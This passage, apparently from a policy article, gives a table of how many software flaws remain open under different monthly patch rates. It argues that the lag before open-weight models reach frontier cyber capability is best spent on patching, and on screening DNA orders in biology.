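| Share of the remaining flaws fixed each month | Still open after 4 months | Still open after 7 months |
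|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 70% |
| 15% | 52% | 32% |
| 30% | 24% | 8% |

If defenders patch 5% of the remaining flaws each month, most will still be open after a seven-month delay before open-weight models arrive. If they patch 30% a month, they will close about three quarters of the flaws in four months. Spending money on installing updates therefore makes each month of delay more valuable. New software will bring new flaws, so defenders will have to keep installing updates after the open-weight models arrive.

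In biology, the most useful defences outside the model are physical checks, such as screening DNA orders, which Righetti and colleagues want governments to require. A supplier can refuse an order regardless of which model designed the DNA. AISI's estimate of the lag covers only cyber tasks, so the time available in biology could be longer or shorter. A few months may be enough for a supplier to improve its screening software, but it is very little time to pass a law that covers every supplier.
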